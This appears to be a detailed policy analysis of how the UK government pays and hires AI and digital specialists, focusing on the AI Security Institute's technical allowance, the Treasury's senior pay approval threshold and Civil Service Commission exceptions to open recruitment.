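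Accepting most self-assessments without much checking would make assessment cheaper, but it would weaken the case for the allowance by turning it into a supplement for everyone in the role. Some departments might be content with that, because their main aim is to fill the job. The Cabinet Office would have less reason to accept it, because it allowed the framework as an exception to its pay limits on the grounds that it rewards skill.

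### Pay that lags behind the market

The limit stayed at £95,000 from 2016 to 2025, while British consumer prices rose by more than a third, so the new maximum of £110,000 was worth less in real terms than £95,000 had been in 2016. Departments do not have to pay up to the new maximum. The Home Office's highest total for 2026-27, at Grade 6, is £95,600.

Ordinary pay rises have lifted base salaries above some of the lower targets. The Home Office says its SEO target range starts at £46,800, but the lowest SEO base salary is now £49,850. An SEO recruit whose assessed target was near the bottom of that range would get no allowance.

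After a 2023 inquiry, the Public Accounts Committee worried that low pay left the government "over-reliant on the goodwill of staff", Computer Weekly reported. The Cabinet Office replied that it was reinvesting efficiency savings to improve specialist pay. Three years later Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's Incubator for AI, was still asking MPs for salaries at which people "do not feel stupid for taking the job". She added that younger people with a dream will accept less, according to the summary of her evidence in Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). This willingness helps a new team recruit, but it is a poor basis for keeping people into their thirties and forties.

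GDS has been analysing market pay for its existing roles and for cyber and senior jobs, and Mian said further reforms to the framework would follow by the end of March 2027. In Civil Service World's *Civil servants to get 3.5% pay rise*, the FDA union welcomed the extra flexibility for specialists in the 2026-27 pay rules but said it would "not be enough" to fix long-standing problems.

### Why AISI does not use the framework

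Other government AI teams have stayed close to the standard grades. The Ministry of Justice, for instance, has created its own three-level career path for engineers in its Justice AI Unit, running from SEO to Grade 6. By contrast, the AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its technical job adverts that the roles are outside the framework because they require deep expertise in the design, safety and robustness of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

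This reason is convincing for AISI's researchers, since six skills written for departments building online services would measure their ability poorly. It is less convincing for AISI's software and machine learning engineers, whose jobs overlap with roles already in the catalogue.

Pay under the framework would also be too low. Its highest permitted total, £110,000, is about £35,000 below AISI's top advertised package. Even if AISI had classified every engineer as a standard machine learning engineer and each had received the best possible assessment, it could not have made the offers it now makes.

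## Setting an offer above the framework: AISI's technical allowance

AISI pays its technical staff on its own scale of five levels, numbered 3 to 7. It assigns each candidate a level, which fixes the base salary, then adds the technical allowance to reach a total within that level's pay band. The figures below come from AISI's advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026. The last column shows AISI's pension contribution, calculated as 28.97 per cent of the base salary.

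| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000 to £75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000 to £135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

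New recruits at the same level all start on the same base salary, so any difference in their pay comes from the allowance. Levels 6 and 7 also share a base salary. Someone who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 therefore gains £10,000 in allowance but no extra pension. AISI calls the total of base salary and allowance "take-home salary" in its adverts, although it is before tax.

The base salaries seem to come from DSIT's ordinary grades. The Level 5 base of £61,620 is the same salary that GDS, then also part of DSIT, offered a Grade 7 product manager in London in June 2026. According to DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), new entrants normally start on the minimum of their pay band, which would explain why each AISI level has a single base salary and not a range.

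A Level 5 specialist at AISI receives an allowance of at least £43,380, nearly five times the most that the product manager could get. DSIT also pays some officials in its ministers' private offices an allowance of up to 18 per cent of base salary, according to a written answer to Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2026). AISI's allowance ranges from 63 per cent of base salary at the bottom of Level 3 to 101 per cent at the top of Level 4.

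### How AISI chooses a level

AISI bases the level on the scope of the role and the candidate's relevant experience, but it does not publish detailed criteria. In a 2025 advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, AISI promised candidates that a "talent partner" would explain its "internal benchmarking process" during the assessment.

AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed on 7 June 2026, was for a team that studies whether AI models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested. It listed the whole pay scale, up to £145,000, but AISI expected to appoint at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. Most people who got that job would therefore earn £85,000 to £95,000, so the top figure is a poor guide to what a typical AISI researcher is paid.

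Level 6 jobs can involve a lot of management. AISI's summer 2026 advert for a *Workstream Lead* offered £125,000 to £135,000 to someone who would run a research team, set its strategy and work with AI companies and national security officials. Its advert for a *Head of Core Technology* offered £135,000 to lead about 15 software engineers. But management may not be essential. In 2024, AISI advertised for senior software engineers at Levels 3 to 6 and asked for significant experience in at least one of five areas, one of which was engineering management. An engineer could therefore in principle have reached Level 6 through technical ability alone, which is hard to do on the ordinary grades.

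AISI publishes its pay bands but, unlike the managers of the digital and data pay framework, does not publish the standard for reaching each level. A candidate can see that Level 5 pays £20,000 more than Level 4, but has little to cite when arguing for the higher level. This gives AISI room to judge unusual careers, such as those of an academic with no industry experience or a self-taught engineer, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether AISI treats similar candidates alike.

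AISI also offers the allowance to people who are not researchers. It told applicants for the August programme manager job that they did not need to be machine learning researchers but had to be fluent enough in the subject to work with people who were. In *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, it looked for a strong software engineer and treated a practical understanding of AI risks as desirable. AISI still places both jobs outside the digital and data pay framework, and gives the same reason as for its research posts.

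In practice, the allowance works as a separate pay scale for AISI's technical jobs. There is a reasonable case for this, because good security engineers are also expensive and AISI would struggle to hire them at half the pay of the researchers they support. But other departments could make the same argument about the market for engineers. The scale covers only technical jobs. The AI Security Institute's *Head of Finance and Business Services AISI* offered £69,675 to £82,860 for a senior non-technical post.

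### The Level 7 package and its pension

In the 2025 adverts, a Level 7 salary of £145,000 consisted of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance, which was 53 per cent of pay. The employer's pension contribution was about £19,900. It would have been about £42,000 if the whole salary had been base pay, so paying part of it as an allowance saved the government about £22,100 a year for each person at Level 7.

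That saving comes at the employee's expense. The civil service pension is a defined benefit scheme, so the pension depends on salary and length of service, not investment returns. Since the allowance does not count as salary for this purpose, a Level 7 specialist builds up a pension like that of a colleague earning £68,770.

The base salary has since risen to £74,605, and the allowance has fallen to £70,395. The allowance is now 48.5 per cent of the top package, but it was more than half until the summer of 2026. The pension contribution has risen to about £21,600, so base salary, allowance and pension contribution now total about £166,600. A director on the ordinary scale with a £145,000 salary would receive about £187,000 in salary and pension contribution. A private company that contributed 5 per cent of salary to a pension would have to offer a salary of about £158,700 to spend as much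 as AISI does.

In one advert, for the Head of Core Technology job, the department promised an employer pension contribution of £39,109, which is 28.97 per cent of the full £135,000 salary. By AISI's own description of its pay, the contribution for a Level 6 job should be about £21,600. The higher figure is probably a mistake. It appears in a standard sentence used in many civil service adverts, and whoever filled it in seems to have applied the percentage to the total salary. An applicant who relied on it would have overestimated the contribution by more than £17,000 a year.

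### Rising base salaries and frozen totals

In 2024 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £135,000, on fixed-term contracts of 18 to 24 months. By April 2025 it had added Level 7, at £145,000, according to a copy of one of its adverts on the job listings site Jobijoba. The other bands have not changed, so Level 3 still starts at £65,000 and Level 6 still ends at £135,000.

The base salaries inside those bands have risen twice, both times in 2026. In spring 2026, an AI Security Institute advert for research scientists still used the 2025 base for Level 4. The first increase appears in the advert that closed on 7 June, and the second in the security engineer advert, which closed on 19 July.

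| Level | Base salary, 2025 | Advert closing 7 June 2026 | Advert closing 19 July 2026 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £37,150 | £39,850 | £4,130 (11.6%) |
| 4 | £42,495 | £44,195 | £47,355 | £4,860 (11.4%) |
| 5 | £55,805 | £58,040 | £61,620 | £5,815 (10.4%) |
| 6 and 7 | £68,770 | £71,525 | £74,605 | £5,835 (8.5%) |

Both times base salaries rose, AISI cut the allowance by the same amount at every level. At the bottom of Level 3, for example, the base salary rose by £4,130 and the allowance fell from £29,280 to £25,150, leaving the total at £65,000. The same would happen to the allowance of the highly rated Home Office engineer whose department raised base salaries but not its pay targets.

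The offers have therefore lost value as prices have risen. The comparison can start in mid-2024 because the Level 3 and Level 6 base salaries were the same in the 2024 and 2025 adverts. Consumer prices rose by 3.6 per cent in the year to June 2025. If they rose by another 3 per cent in the following year, the £65,000 at the bottom of Level 3 was worth about £60,900 in mid-2024 money by mid-2026, a real-terms cut of 6 per cent. If second-year inflation was between 2 and 4 per cent, the cut was about 5 to 7 per cent. To match inflation under the 3 per cent assumption, AISI would have had to raise the bottom of Level 3 to about £69,400 and the top of Level 6 to about £144,000, which is almost what it now pays at Level 7.

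A higher base salary raises the pension contribution, by about £1,200 a year at Level 3. Including that contribution, the package at the bottom of the level grew by 1.6 per cent in two years, still well below inflation.

These figures are for offers to new recruits. AISI may have treated its existing staff better, for instance by moving them up within their band or to a higher level. If it applied the same offset to them, a specialist who stayed at the same point on the scale received no pay rise, while colleagues on ordinary salaries received the annual award.

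The Cabinet Office's pay rules may have encouraged DSIT to leave the totals unchanged. A higher allowance counts towards the annual limit on pay rises, so DSIT would have had to fit it within that limit alongside the pay award for everyone else. Keeping the totals fixed also gradually makes AISI's pay less unusual, because each rise in base salary replaces some of the allowance with ordinary civil service pay.

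### Offers above £145,000

In *Research Director* (August 2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it generally paid senior technical staff £105,000 to £145,000 but would "consider higher salaries" for this role. The director would lead one of three research teams, or propose a new one, and help set the research agenda for a technical staff of about 100. AISI wanted someone who had run a successful research team in a company or university and typically had at least five years' experience of modern machine learning research.

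AISI did not state a maximum, and a high enough offer would have needed the Treasury's approval. But the advert shows that AISI did not regard £145,000 as an absolute limit. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that £145,000 was the most that staff "other than senior leaders" could earn.

Even a much larger allowance would not match the offers some of these people have had. According to The Star, many AISI staff walked away from multimillion-dollar pay packages. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000, so a $2 million package is roughly ten times AISI's Level 7 pay. Doubling the Level 7 allowance would raise the total to about £215,000, still a seventh of that package. The allowance is more likely to influence people who would accept a large pay cut to work on AI risks but could not, or would not, live on a Grade 7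 salary in London.

Besides pay, AISI offers these candidates access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and the freedom to do research without having to produce a commercial product. It can also sponsor visas for technical jobs, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The 2024 software engineer advert ruled out sponsorship for that campaign, so some foreign engineers could not have taken the job at any salary.

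In July 2026 AISI advertised for an official to lead projects on the technical allowance and on retention (*AISI Pay and Reward Lead*). The job included modelling pay, collecting evidence about the market and coordinating individual cases for senior salaries. The official would also develop "non-standard reward approaches" and discuss them with DSIT and other parts of government. AISI described this work as a top priority for its director and its chief technical officer. The salary was £44,620, about £20,000 less than the lowest technical package.

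The advert suggests that AISI's leaders were not satisfied with the allowance. One of AISI's measures of success for the new official was "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues", which implies that decisions had been slow or their basis unclear. The emphasis on retention is also understandable after two years of frozen bands, because staff who accepted £95,000 in 2024 will notice that it is worth less each year, while a new recruit can decide whether £95,000 is enough before accepting it.

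### Who approved the allowance

The government does not appear to have published the business case for the technical allowance, or said who approved it and on what terms. AISI's adverts do not cite any authority for paying its technical staff differently.

AISI's unusual appointments are better documented. The Civil Service Commission described its arrangement with AISI in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), along with the safeguards, which include publishing certain senior appointments. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, credited the process with enabling AISI to "compete successfully" for sought-after specialists. But the Commission regulates how departments choose people, so its permission to appoint a researcher quickly does not determine what the department may pay.

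The general pay rules suggest two plausible routes. DSIT could have fitted the allowance within its annual pay limit, which might have been feasible when AISI had only a few technical staff. Or it could have made a pay flexibility case to the Treasury, citing its recruitment problems. The rules may have been different in 2023, when ministers were keen for the original taskforce to start work quickly. The adverts don't show which route DSIT used.

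AISI's adverts include neither a promise that the allowance is permanent nor a warning that it can be withdrawn, like the one the Home Office gives about its own allowance. It is also unclear whether someone who moves to an ordinary job elsewhere in government would keep the allowance. If not, a Level 7 specialist who moved on the same base salary would lose almost half their pay.

The terms would also help explain why the bands were frozen. If the Treasury or Cabinet Office approved fixed totals for each level, AISI could not raise them without further approval. If it approved only a budget, AISI could have raised the bands but chose not to. MPs would need to know which is true before blaming either AISI or the central departments for the fall in the value of AISI's offers.

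A shortage of money is a less convincing explanation. An extra £10,000 a year for each of 100 technical staff would cost £1 million, with no additional pension contributions if AISI paid it all as an allowance. That is 1.5 per cent of the £66 million annual budget AISI listed in mid-2026. The government has since promised it a further £120 million, as announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The harder problem for ministers is probably the precedent a rise would set, because other departments also cannot recruit all the specialists they need.

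AISI's base salaries appear to follow DSIT's grades, but in July 2026 it moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, which has its own pay ranges. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned in the House of Lords that this kind of reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly. The August advert still had the same levels, base salaries and allowances as the one that closed in July. But the Cabinet Office writes the pay rules for the rest of the civil service, and it will have to decide how far to let its own staff depart from them.

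## Getting Treasury approval for high salaries

AISI's published pay scale stops at £145,000, but in 2025 the institute told candidates for a research director job that it would consider paying more. If it offered one of them over £174,000, its parent department would normally need approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury. This rule applies across central government and does not cap pay. Under HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025), officials and ministers should examine an offer more closely the further it is above the threshold.

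### Which jobs and payments count

The control covers new appointments in every body that the Office for National Statistics classes as central government. Central government includes many arm's-length bodies as well as departments, so moving AISI out of its department would not by itself exempt it. In public corporations, which are government-owned bodies that trade commercially, the control covers only the chief executive, anyone who earns at least as much, and people whom ministers appoint or approve.

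The department calculates total pay by adding base salary, fees, allowances and any employer pension contribution above the normal level. AISI therefore cannot avoid the control by paying people through its technical allowance, and a Level 7 specialist counts as earning the full £145,000.

Performance pay does not count towards the approval threshold either, because the £25,000 limit on a year's bonuses applies separately. In principle, a department could pay someone £174,000 plus a £25,000 bonus, £199,000 in all, without Treasury approval.

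For part-time staff, the department scales the threshold down, using a working year of 260 days. For someone who works three days a week, pay above £104,400 needs approval. People who work less than two days a week and earn less than £40,000 in any 12 months are exempt. AISI could use this exemption to hire a professor for one day a week at almost £770 a day, equivalent to a full-time salary of nearly £200,000. The bonus limit is also lower for anyone in post for less than a year, at £12,500 for a six-month contract.

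When a private company lends someone to the government, only the amount the department reimburses counts toward the threshold for Treasury approval. In the Treasury's example, a secondee earns £250,000 and the department pays £100,000 of it, so approval is not needed.

Existing staff need approval if a change to their pay or terms takes them over the threshold, unless the change is an annual pay award of 6 per cent or less. If the Chief Secretary has already approved someone's pay, the department can replace that person and offer the successor up to 5 per cent more without a new application.

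### Separate controls on senior pay and annual rises

The Treasury's threshold does not match the senior civil service pay bands, so a director's salary can need approval only from the Cabinet Office. A director general's salary of £180,000 is within the normal band but above the Treasury's threshold.

The highest salaries can require both kinds of approval. In *Permanent Secretaries*, Murray (2025) told Parliament that since July 2024 the Treasury and the Cabinet Office had let two departments, the Department of Health and Social Care and the Foreign Office, exceed the pay band for permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments. In September 2025 their permanent secretaries earned at least £310,000 and £235,000 respectively.

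Departments can now approve the Pivotal Role Allowance themselves, within the overall limit on such spending. They use it to keep senior staff in critical jobs. Before the changes announced in the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025), the Cabinet Office had to approve every allowance, and the Chief Secretary had to approve any above £15,000. The allowance still counts towards the £174,000 threshold. A department would therefore need approval to pay a digital director £190,000, made up of a £145,000 salary and the £45,000 allowance planned for such jobs.

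The annual limit on pay rises applies to a department's whole paybill, so a department could need a pay flexibility case to give junior staff a large rise even if none of them earned close to £174,000.

### From the department's case to the minister's decision

The department should apply before it advertises the job. For a civil service post, it first contacts the Cabinet Office's pay team, then completes a standard form. The form covers the job's objectives and budget, the proposed salary, allowances, bonus and pension, and what the last person in the job earned. The department must also say whether it considered basing the job outside London.

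Most of the argument concerns the labour market. The department has to show which employers it competes with and what they pay, using sources such as independent pay surveys, heads of government professions and recent approvals for similar jobs. It can use figures from headhunters, but not as its main source. If it relies on private sector salaries, it must explain how far it competes with private companies. AISI could do this easily, since several of its senior recruits came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

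Next, the department's accounting officer and its minister must both approve the case before the Treasury formally considers it. The accounting officer is the department's most senior official and is personally answerable to Parliament for how the department uses public money.

The Cabinet Office can ask for more evidence before it sends the case on. For senior civil service posts, the civil service's chief operating officer can approve some packages on the Chief Secretary's behalf. This may not help AISI's researchers, because their base salaries come from lower grades. Other cases go to the head of the Treasury and then to the Chief Secretary, who approves or rejects the package.

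The approved figure is a maximum. The Chief Secretary may also agree a higher figure for an exceptional candidate, but the department must not advertise it. If the preferred candidate asks for more than the approved amount, the department has to apply again before appointing them.

A department that ignores the rules can lose up to five times the person's pay from its budget, or £900,000 for a £180,000 salary. The National Audit Office may also qualify the department's accounts, which means formally reporting a problem with them to Parliament.

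In the last stage, the Cabinet Office publishes a list of senior officials who earn more than £174,000. It uses the same threshold as the Treasury to support the pay controls (Cabinet Office, 2026). The list is meant to be annual, but none appeared between July 2023 and March 2026. Turley (2025), in *Senior Civil Servants*, told Parliament that departments were still collecting the data and that the government would publish it after checking the personal information. There was no list for September 2023 or September 2024, when AISI and the taskforce before it were hiring their first researchers.

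### How long approval takes

The Treasury tells departments to allow at least three weeks after it receives the form. The Cabinet Office's questions and the department's own approvals take extra time. In urgent cases, officials can start discussing the job before they have all the information.

The average wait does not seem to have been published. In education, where the process is different, the Department for Education took nearly six months to decide one case, according to Tes' *DfE takes nearly 6 months to decide senior pay case* (2026). Tes also found significant delays in approving the salaries of further education leaders. A wait that long would be hard on an AI researcher with another job offer.

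The Treasury does not appear to publish how many cases it refuses. The nearest figure is for contractors who charge more than £1,000 a day, because hiring them required Cabinet Office approval. According to the Office for Value for Money, the Cabinet Office approved all 246 requests it received in 2024, although it asked for more information about some of them. The Treasury may be stricter about senior salaries. Even a low refusal rate would not prove that the control has little effect, because a department that expects a refusal can offer a lower salary or not apply.

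### The threshold since 2010

The Treasury has overseen public sector pay policy for most of the past century, but the present control on high salaries dates from 2010. The new coalition government wanted to limit the number of officials who earned more than the Prime Minister's £142,500, so it required approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury for new appointments above that amount.

The Treasury raised the threshold to £150,000 in 2017 and to £174,000 in June 2025. It also raised the bonus limit from £17,500 to £25,000 in June 2025, according to *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval* (Markson, 2025). A Treasury spokesperson explained that average pay had risen since 2017 and called the increase in the threshold "below inflation". The threshold rose by 16 per cent while prices rose by about a third, so it would have had to be about £200,000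 to keep its 2017 value.

The wording also changed slightly, from salaries of £150,000 or more to salaries above £174,000. The higher threshold exempted every director on the normal pay scale from Treasury approval, including the director of AISI, whose advertised salary range ends at £162,500. Under the old threshold, an offer near the top of that range would have needed approval.

The June 2025 rules were stricter in other respects. Departments could previously give people above the threshold annual awards of up to 9 per cent without seeking approval, but the Treasury cut this limit to 6 per cent. It also let departments offer the next holder of an approved post up to 2 per cent more than their predecessor. It raised that limit to 5 per cent in November 2025, as reported in Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval*.

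The government now plans to update the threshold regularly in line with the Prime Minister's salary, which would restore the original link but leaves open which salary figure it will use. According to the Cabinet Office's *Salaries of members of His Majesty's Government* (2026), the Prime Minister was entitled to £83,837 for the job in September 2026 but claimed £75,440, in addition to an MP's salary. The threshold would be £8,397 higher if the government used the entitlement rather than the amount claimed.

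Neither figure follows the market for AI researchers. By law, ministers' salary entitlements rise with the average pay of senior civil servants, but the Prime Minister has frozen the amount ministers actually claim. The threshold had not changed by October 2026, when Tes reported that the Department for Education was introducing approvals for academy trust salaries above £174,000.

### Whether AISI priced its top jobs to avoid the control

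AISI had introduced its £145,000 level by April 2025, when the threshold was still £150,000. No published document gives the threshold as the reason for the figure, but the structure of AISI's pay scale suggests it was.

AISI's Level 7 is a single salary of £145,000, which is £5,000 below the old threshold for Treasury approval. Each of the other levels starts £20,000 above the one below and covers a range of £10,000. If Level 7 followed the same pattern, it would run from £145,000 to £155,000, and AISI would have needed approval for anyone in the top half of that range.

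It is less clear how the higher threshold affected AISI's pay. If the threshold was the only obstacle, AISI could have extended Level 7 to £155,000 after June 2025, but its adverts still gave £145,000 in August 2026. However, AISI left all its other bands unchanged too, so it may have needed permission to change any of them. The research director advert, which mentioned higher salaries, appeared two months after the threshold rose, when AISI could have offered up to £29,000 more than its Level 7 rate without the Chief Secretary's approval.

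Most likely, the threshold set the top of Level 7 pay in 2025 and something else has kept it there since. This is an inference from the numbers, and AISI may instead have decided that £145,000 was enough, or as much as it could justify to colleagues.

GDS may have done something similar. Mike Bracken's reported salary in 2011 was £142,000, £500 below the threshold at the time. One salary is weak evidence, but it is hard to think of a labour market reason for that exact figure.

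### Technical posts above the threshold

The latest list of high earners covers people in post on 30 September 2025. It includes 568 officials, down from 664 in 2022 (Markson, 2026, *High earners list published for first time in three years*). The earlier list had a lower threshold, £150,000, so the drop does not mean that fewer officials are highly paid. ARIA's chief executive earned more than anyone else outside the government's commercial bodies.

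These are some of the technical jobs in the Cabinet Office's *Salaries of senior public officials in post as at 30 September 2025* (2026):

| Organisation | Job | Grade | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC | Chief digital and information officer | Director general | £205,000 to £209,999 |
| Ministry of Defence | Chief information officer | Director general | £205,000 to £209,999 |
| Defence Equipment and Support | Chief information officer | Director | £200,000 to £204,999 |
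| NHS England | Chief data and analytics officer | Director general | £195,000 to £199,999 |
| Ministry of Defence | Chief data officer | Director | £185,000 to £189,999 |
| NHS England | Deputy director of information security | Deputy director | £174,000 to £179,999 |

Of the jobs in the table, the Ministry of Defence's chief data officer is the closest to AISI's work, with responsibility for expanding the use of data and AI across defence. But like the others, it is a leadership job. These jobs show that the government will pay technologists well above AISI's top rate to run large organisations or programmes, but not that it would pay the same to someone whose main job was research.

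The government does pay some medical specialists that much. NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages blood donation and organ transplants, had several consultant doctors on the list, including a haematologist on at least £210,000. Medicine has long-established pay scales for senior practitioners, so a highly paid doctor sets less of a precedent than a highly paid AI researcher would.

Finance is another exception. UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, had a chief risk officer on at least £225,000 and a director of lending to large companies on at least £190,000. Both salaries are listed as approved by the Treasury. Few other entries have a note like this, and some officials did not need approval to be on the list. The British Council's deputy chief executive, for instance, crossed the threshold through an ordinary annual pay award. An official's inclusion therefore does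 not necessarily mean that a minister agreed to the salary.

### The case for central control

Ministers and officials defend the control mainly as a check on public spending. When the 2021 list of high earners came out, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that high public salaries "must be justified" and that ministers approved all salaries of £150,000 or more, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service high-earner ranks swell by 8.5%, transparency data shows*. In January 2026 James Murray, then Chief Secretary, was asked whether the government had assessed how the higher threshold would affect salaries. He called the process "an additional layer of scrutiny" but gave no assessment (Murray, 2026, *Senior Civil Servants*).

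The Treasury also wants departments to consider how a high salary would affect the rest of the public sector. It can compare applications from different departments, which makes it harder for two of them to bid against each other for the same person. Some central control makes sense here because neither department would bear the full cost of a bidding war. But the present control only limits bidding at the highest salaries. The Home Office and GDS can offer technologists very different pay without either coming close to £174,000.

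Generous pensions are another reason to be cautious about matching private salaries. The Institute for Government estimates that the civil service pension in effect closes about half the pay gap with the private sector. This argument is weaker for AISI because its technical staff earn no pension on a large part of their pay.

### The case against it

Critics of central control have often worked in it. Lord Macpherson, a former head of the Treasury, told the Office for Value for Money that the spread of central controls had "increased bureaucracy, reduced innovation and weakened accountability". Joe Hill, policy director of the think tank Re:State and a former civil servant, wanted the Treasury to spend less time approving small sums. Both were discussing spending controls in general, not senior pay.

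The Office for Value for Money found that departments complained most often about delay. It proposed leaving more decisions to departments, but kept central approval for salaries above £174,000. In November 2025, DSIT could usually spend up to £30 million on a day-to-day programme without the Treasury's explicit consent, but it needed approval to offer someone a salary of £175,000. The Treasury could reply that other employees cite a high salary when they ask for a rise, but rarely cite a programme budget.

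Delay is probably more damaging in AI than in most fields, because the strongest candidates often have other offers. No published figures show how many candidates the government has lost to delays. The Treasury advises departments to get approval before advertising, to avoid delays and "potential embarrassment" with candidates. This works when the department knows in advance what it will have to pay, but is less useful when an outstanding researcher applies unexpectedly and wants more than the advertised salary.

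A threshold also gives departments a reason to set pay just below it, as AISI may have done. The published list cannot show how common this is, because it leaves out everyone under the threshold. To find out, someone would have to check whether the salaries that departments publish for all their senior civil servants clustered just below £150,000 before June 2025. Those data would still leave out AISI's specialists if they are not in the senior civil service.

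### Approval for a group of jobs

The Treasury can approve several high salaries at once through a delegation. A public body might get permission to fill a set number of posts above the threshold, or to spend a fixed amount on senior pay, for perhaps three years. Ministers would still control the total cost, but the body would not have to apply separately for each candidate. It normally has to base its case on the lower quartile of private sector pay, which is the level that three-quarters of comparable private sector employees earn more than.

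This would seem to suit AISI, but one of the standard conditions is that nobody appointed under a delegation can earn more than the organisation's chief executive. If the Treasury based that limit on the salary of AISI's director, which is advertised at up to £162,500, AISI could not use the delegation for anyone earning above £174,000. It would need either a higher salary for the director or an exception for researchers.

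The government has made an exception for its largest construction and infrastructure schemes. Government Project Delivery, which oversees how the civil service manages projects, says the bodies running "mega projects" can set pay for specialist jobs that need skills civil servants do not usually have. That description would fit much of AISI's work, but a mega project normally has to cost more than £10 billion over its lifetime, far beyond AISI's budget.

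## Appointing specialists without open competition

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires departments to select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The ordinary process is slower than many AI researchers expect. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, for a way to hire some of its specialists without such a competition.

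### The merit rule

Selection on merit has been the basis of civil service recruitment since the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. Parliament made it a legal requirement in 2010 and left the details to the Commission. The Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) defines merit as appointing the best available person, judged against published criteria. It also requires departments to recruit fairly, by assessing everyone objectively and consistently, and openly, by advertising jobs publicly and letting anyone apply.

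A panel of at least two people ranks the suitable candidates, and the department must offer the job to the one ranked first. This makes it hard to hire quickly. If an excellent machine learning engineer applies on the first day of a four-week advert, the department can't safely make an offer until it has assessed everyone else, because a later applicant may be better. Continuous recruitment for several jobs has a similar problem, since the department can't appoint anyone who did less well than someone it turned down.

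A department also needs the Commission's approval to pay more than 20 per cent above the advertised salary, because a higher figure in the advert might have attracted better candidates. For a job advertised at AISI's top rate of £145,000, it needs approval to pay more than £174,000, which happens to be the Treasury's threshold too.

### The permitted exceptions

Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* lets the Civil Service Commission write exceptions to open competition into its rules. The Commission's *Exceptions* gives two possible grounds: the needs of the civil service, or its participation in a government employment scheme. There are ten kinds of exception, including secondments and the return of former civil servants.

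Two of the exceptions to open competition suit AI specialists. Exception 1 allows a temporary appointment when the need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition. Exception 4 allows the appointment of someone with highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks, when an open competition would probably not find anyone in time. Both allow appointments of up to two years.

Departments can make most exceptions themselves. They need the Commission's approval in advance for anyone at Pay Band 2 (director level) or above, and for anyone in a lower grade whose salary reaches the Pay Band 2 minimum. They also need approval to keep someone beyond two years, and usually to give the same person a second exception within 12 months.

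AISI's Level 5 starts at £105,000, the 2026-27 minimum for directors (Pay Band 2), so appointing anyone at Level 5 or above without open competition requires the Commission's approval. Level 4 ends at £95,000, so AISI's department can make those appointments itself. If the minimum for directors rises again while AISI's pay bands stay frozen, some Level 5 recruits will no longer need approval, although their jobs will be the same.

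The Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 4,498 exceptions to open competition in 2024-25, about 7 per cent of all civil service appointments. Most did not go to the Commission, which considered 461 requests that year and refused eight. Owen (2025), in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, reported 442 requests between January and November 2025, 176 of them for people at director level or on equivalent pay.

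### AISI's class approval

AISI told the Civil Service Commission that its candidates expected to start work about a week after applying. According to the Commission, DSIT, then AISI's parent department, argued that the team had an urgent goal and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

The Civil Service Commission normally considers one person and one job at a time. Its *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists, for example, a six-month secondment for a clean power adviser at the energy department, approved on 1 December 2025. For AISI, the Commission instead piloted a class approval, in which it agreed to a number of appointments of a certain kind before AISI had chosen the people.

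The Commission limited the types of role AISI could fill this way and required it to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments. The pilot began with a small number of people. After AISI improved its procedures and reporting, the Commission increased DSIT's allowance, though its account of the pilot does not give the size of either allowance. The Commission then offered the same approach to other organisations.

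The class approval mainly saved AISI time, because the Civil Service Commission rarely refuses individual requests. In 2024-25 the Commission received 126 requests for new appointments at director level or on equivalent pay, approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and refused none. With the class approval, AISI does not have to write a case for each candidate and wait for the Commission to consider it.

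It is doubtful that AISI now hires people in a week. The Commission says candidates expect to be hired that quickly, but it does not say the pilot achieved this, and it gives no hiring times from before or after the pilot. AISI's selection process can involve six tests and interviews, which would be hard to fit into a week even for a candidate with no other commitments.

The Commission issued ten class approvals in 2024-25. One let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians for up to five years to learn to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Another let the Central Digital and Data Office borrow digital specialists from outside organisations. These specialists would work in grades from Grade 7 to deputy director but be paid at director level, much like AISI's senior researchers.

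### Whom AISI appointed

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 has 33 entries. Fifteen are 24-month temporary appointments at AISI under Exception 1. The other 18 are secondments, including those of 12 lawyers to the Competition and Markets Authority for between five and eight months.

| Type of work | AISI posts on the list |
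|---|---|
| Research | Head of alignment, research lead, senior research scientist, societal resilience data scientist |
| Research engineering | Lead research engineer, two research engineers |
| Software engineering | Software engineering lead, software engineering manager, two software engineers |
| Testing, security and coordination | Head of testing, chief information security officer, technical programme manager, technical engagement lead |

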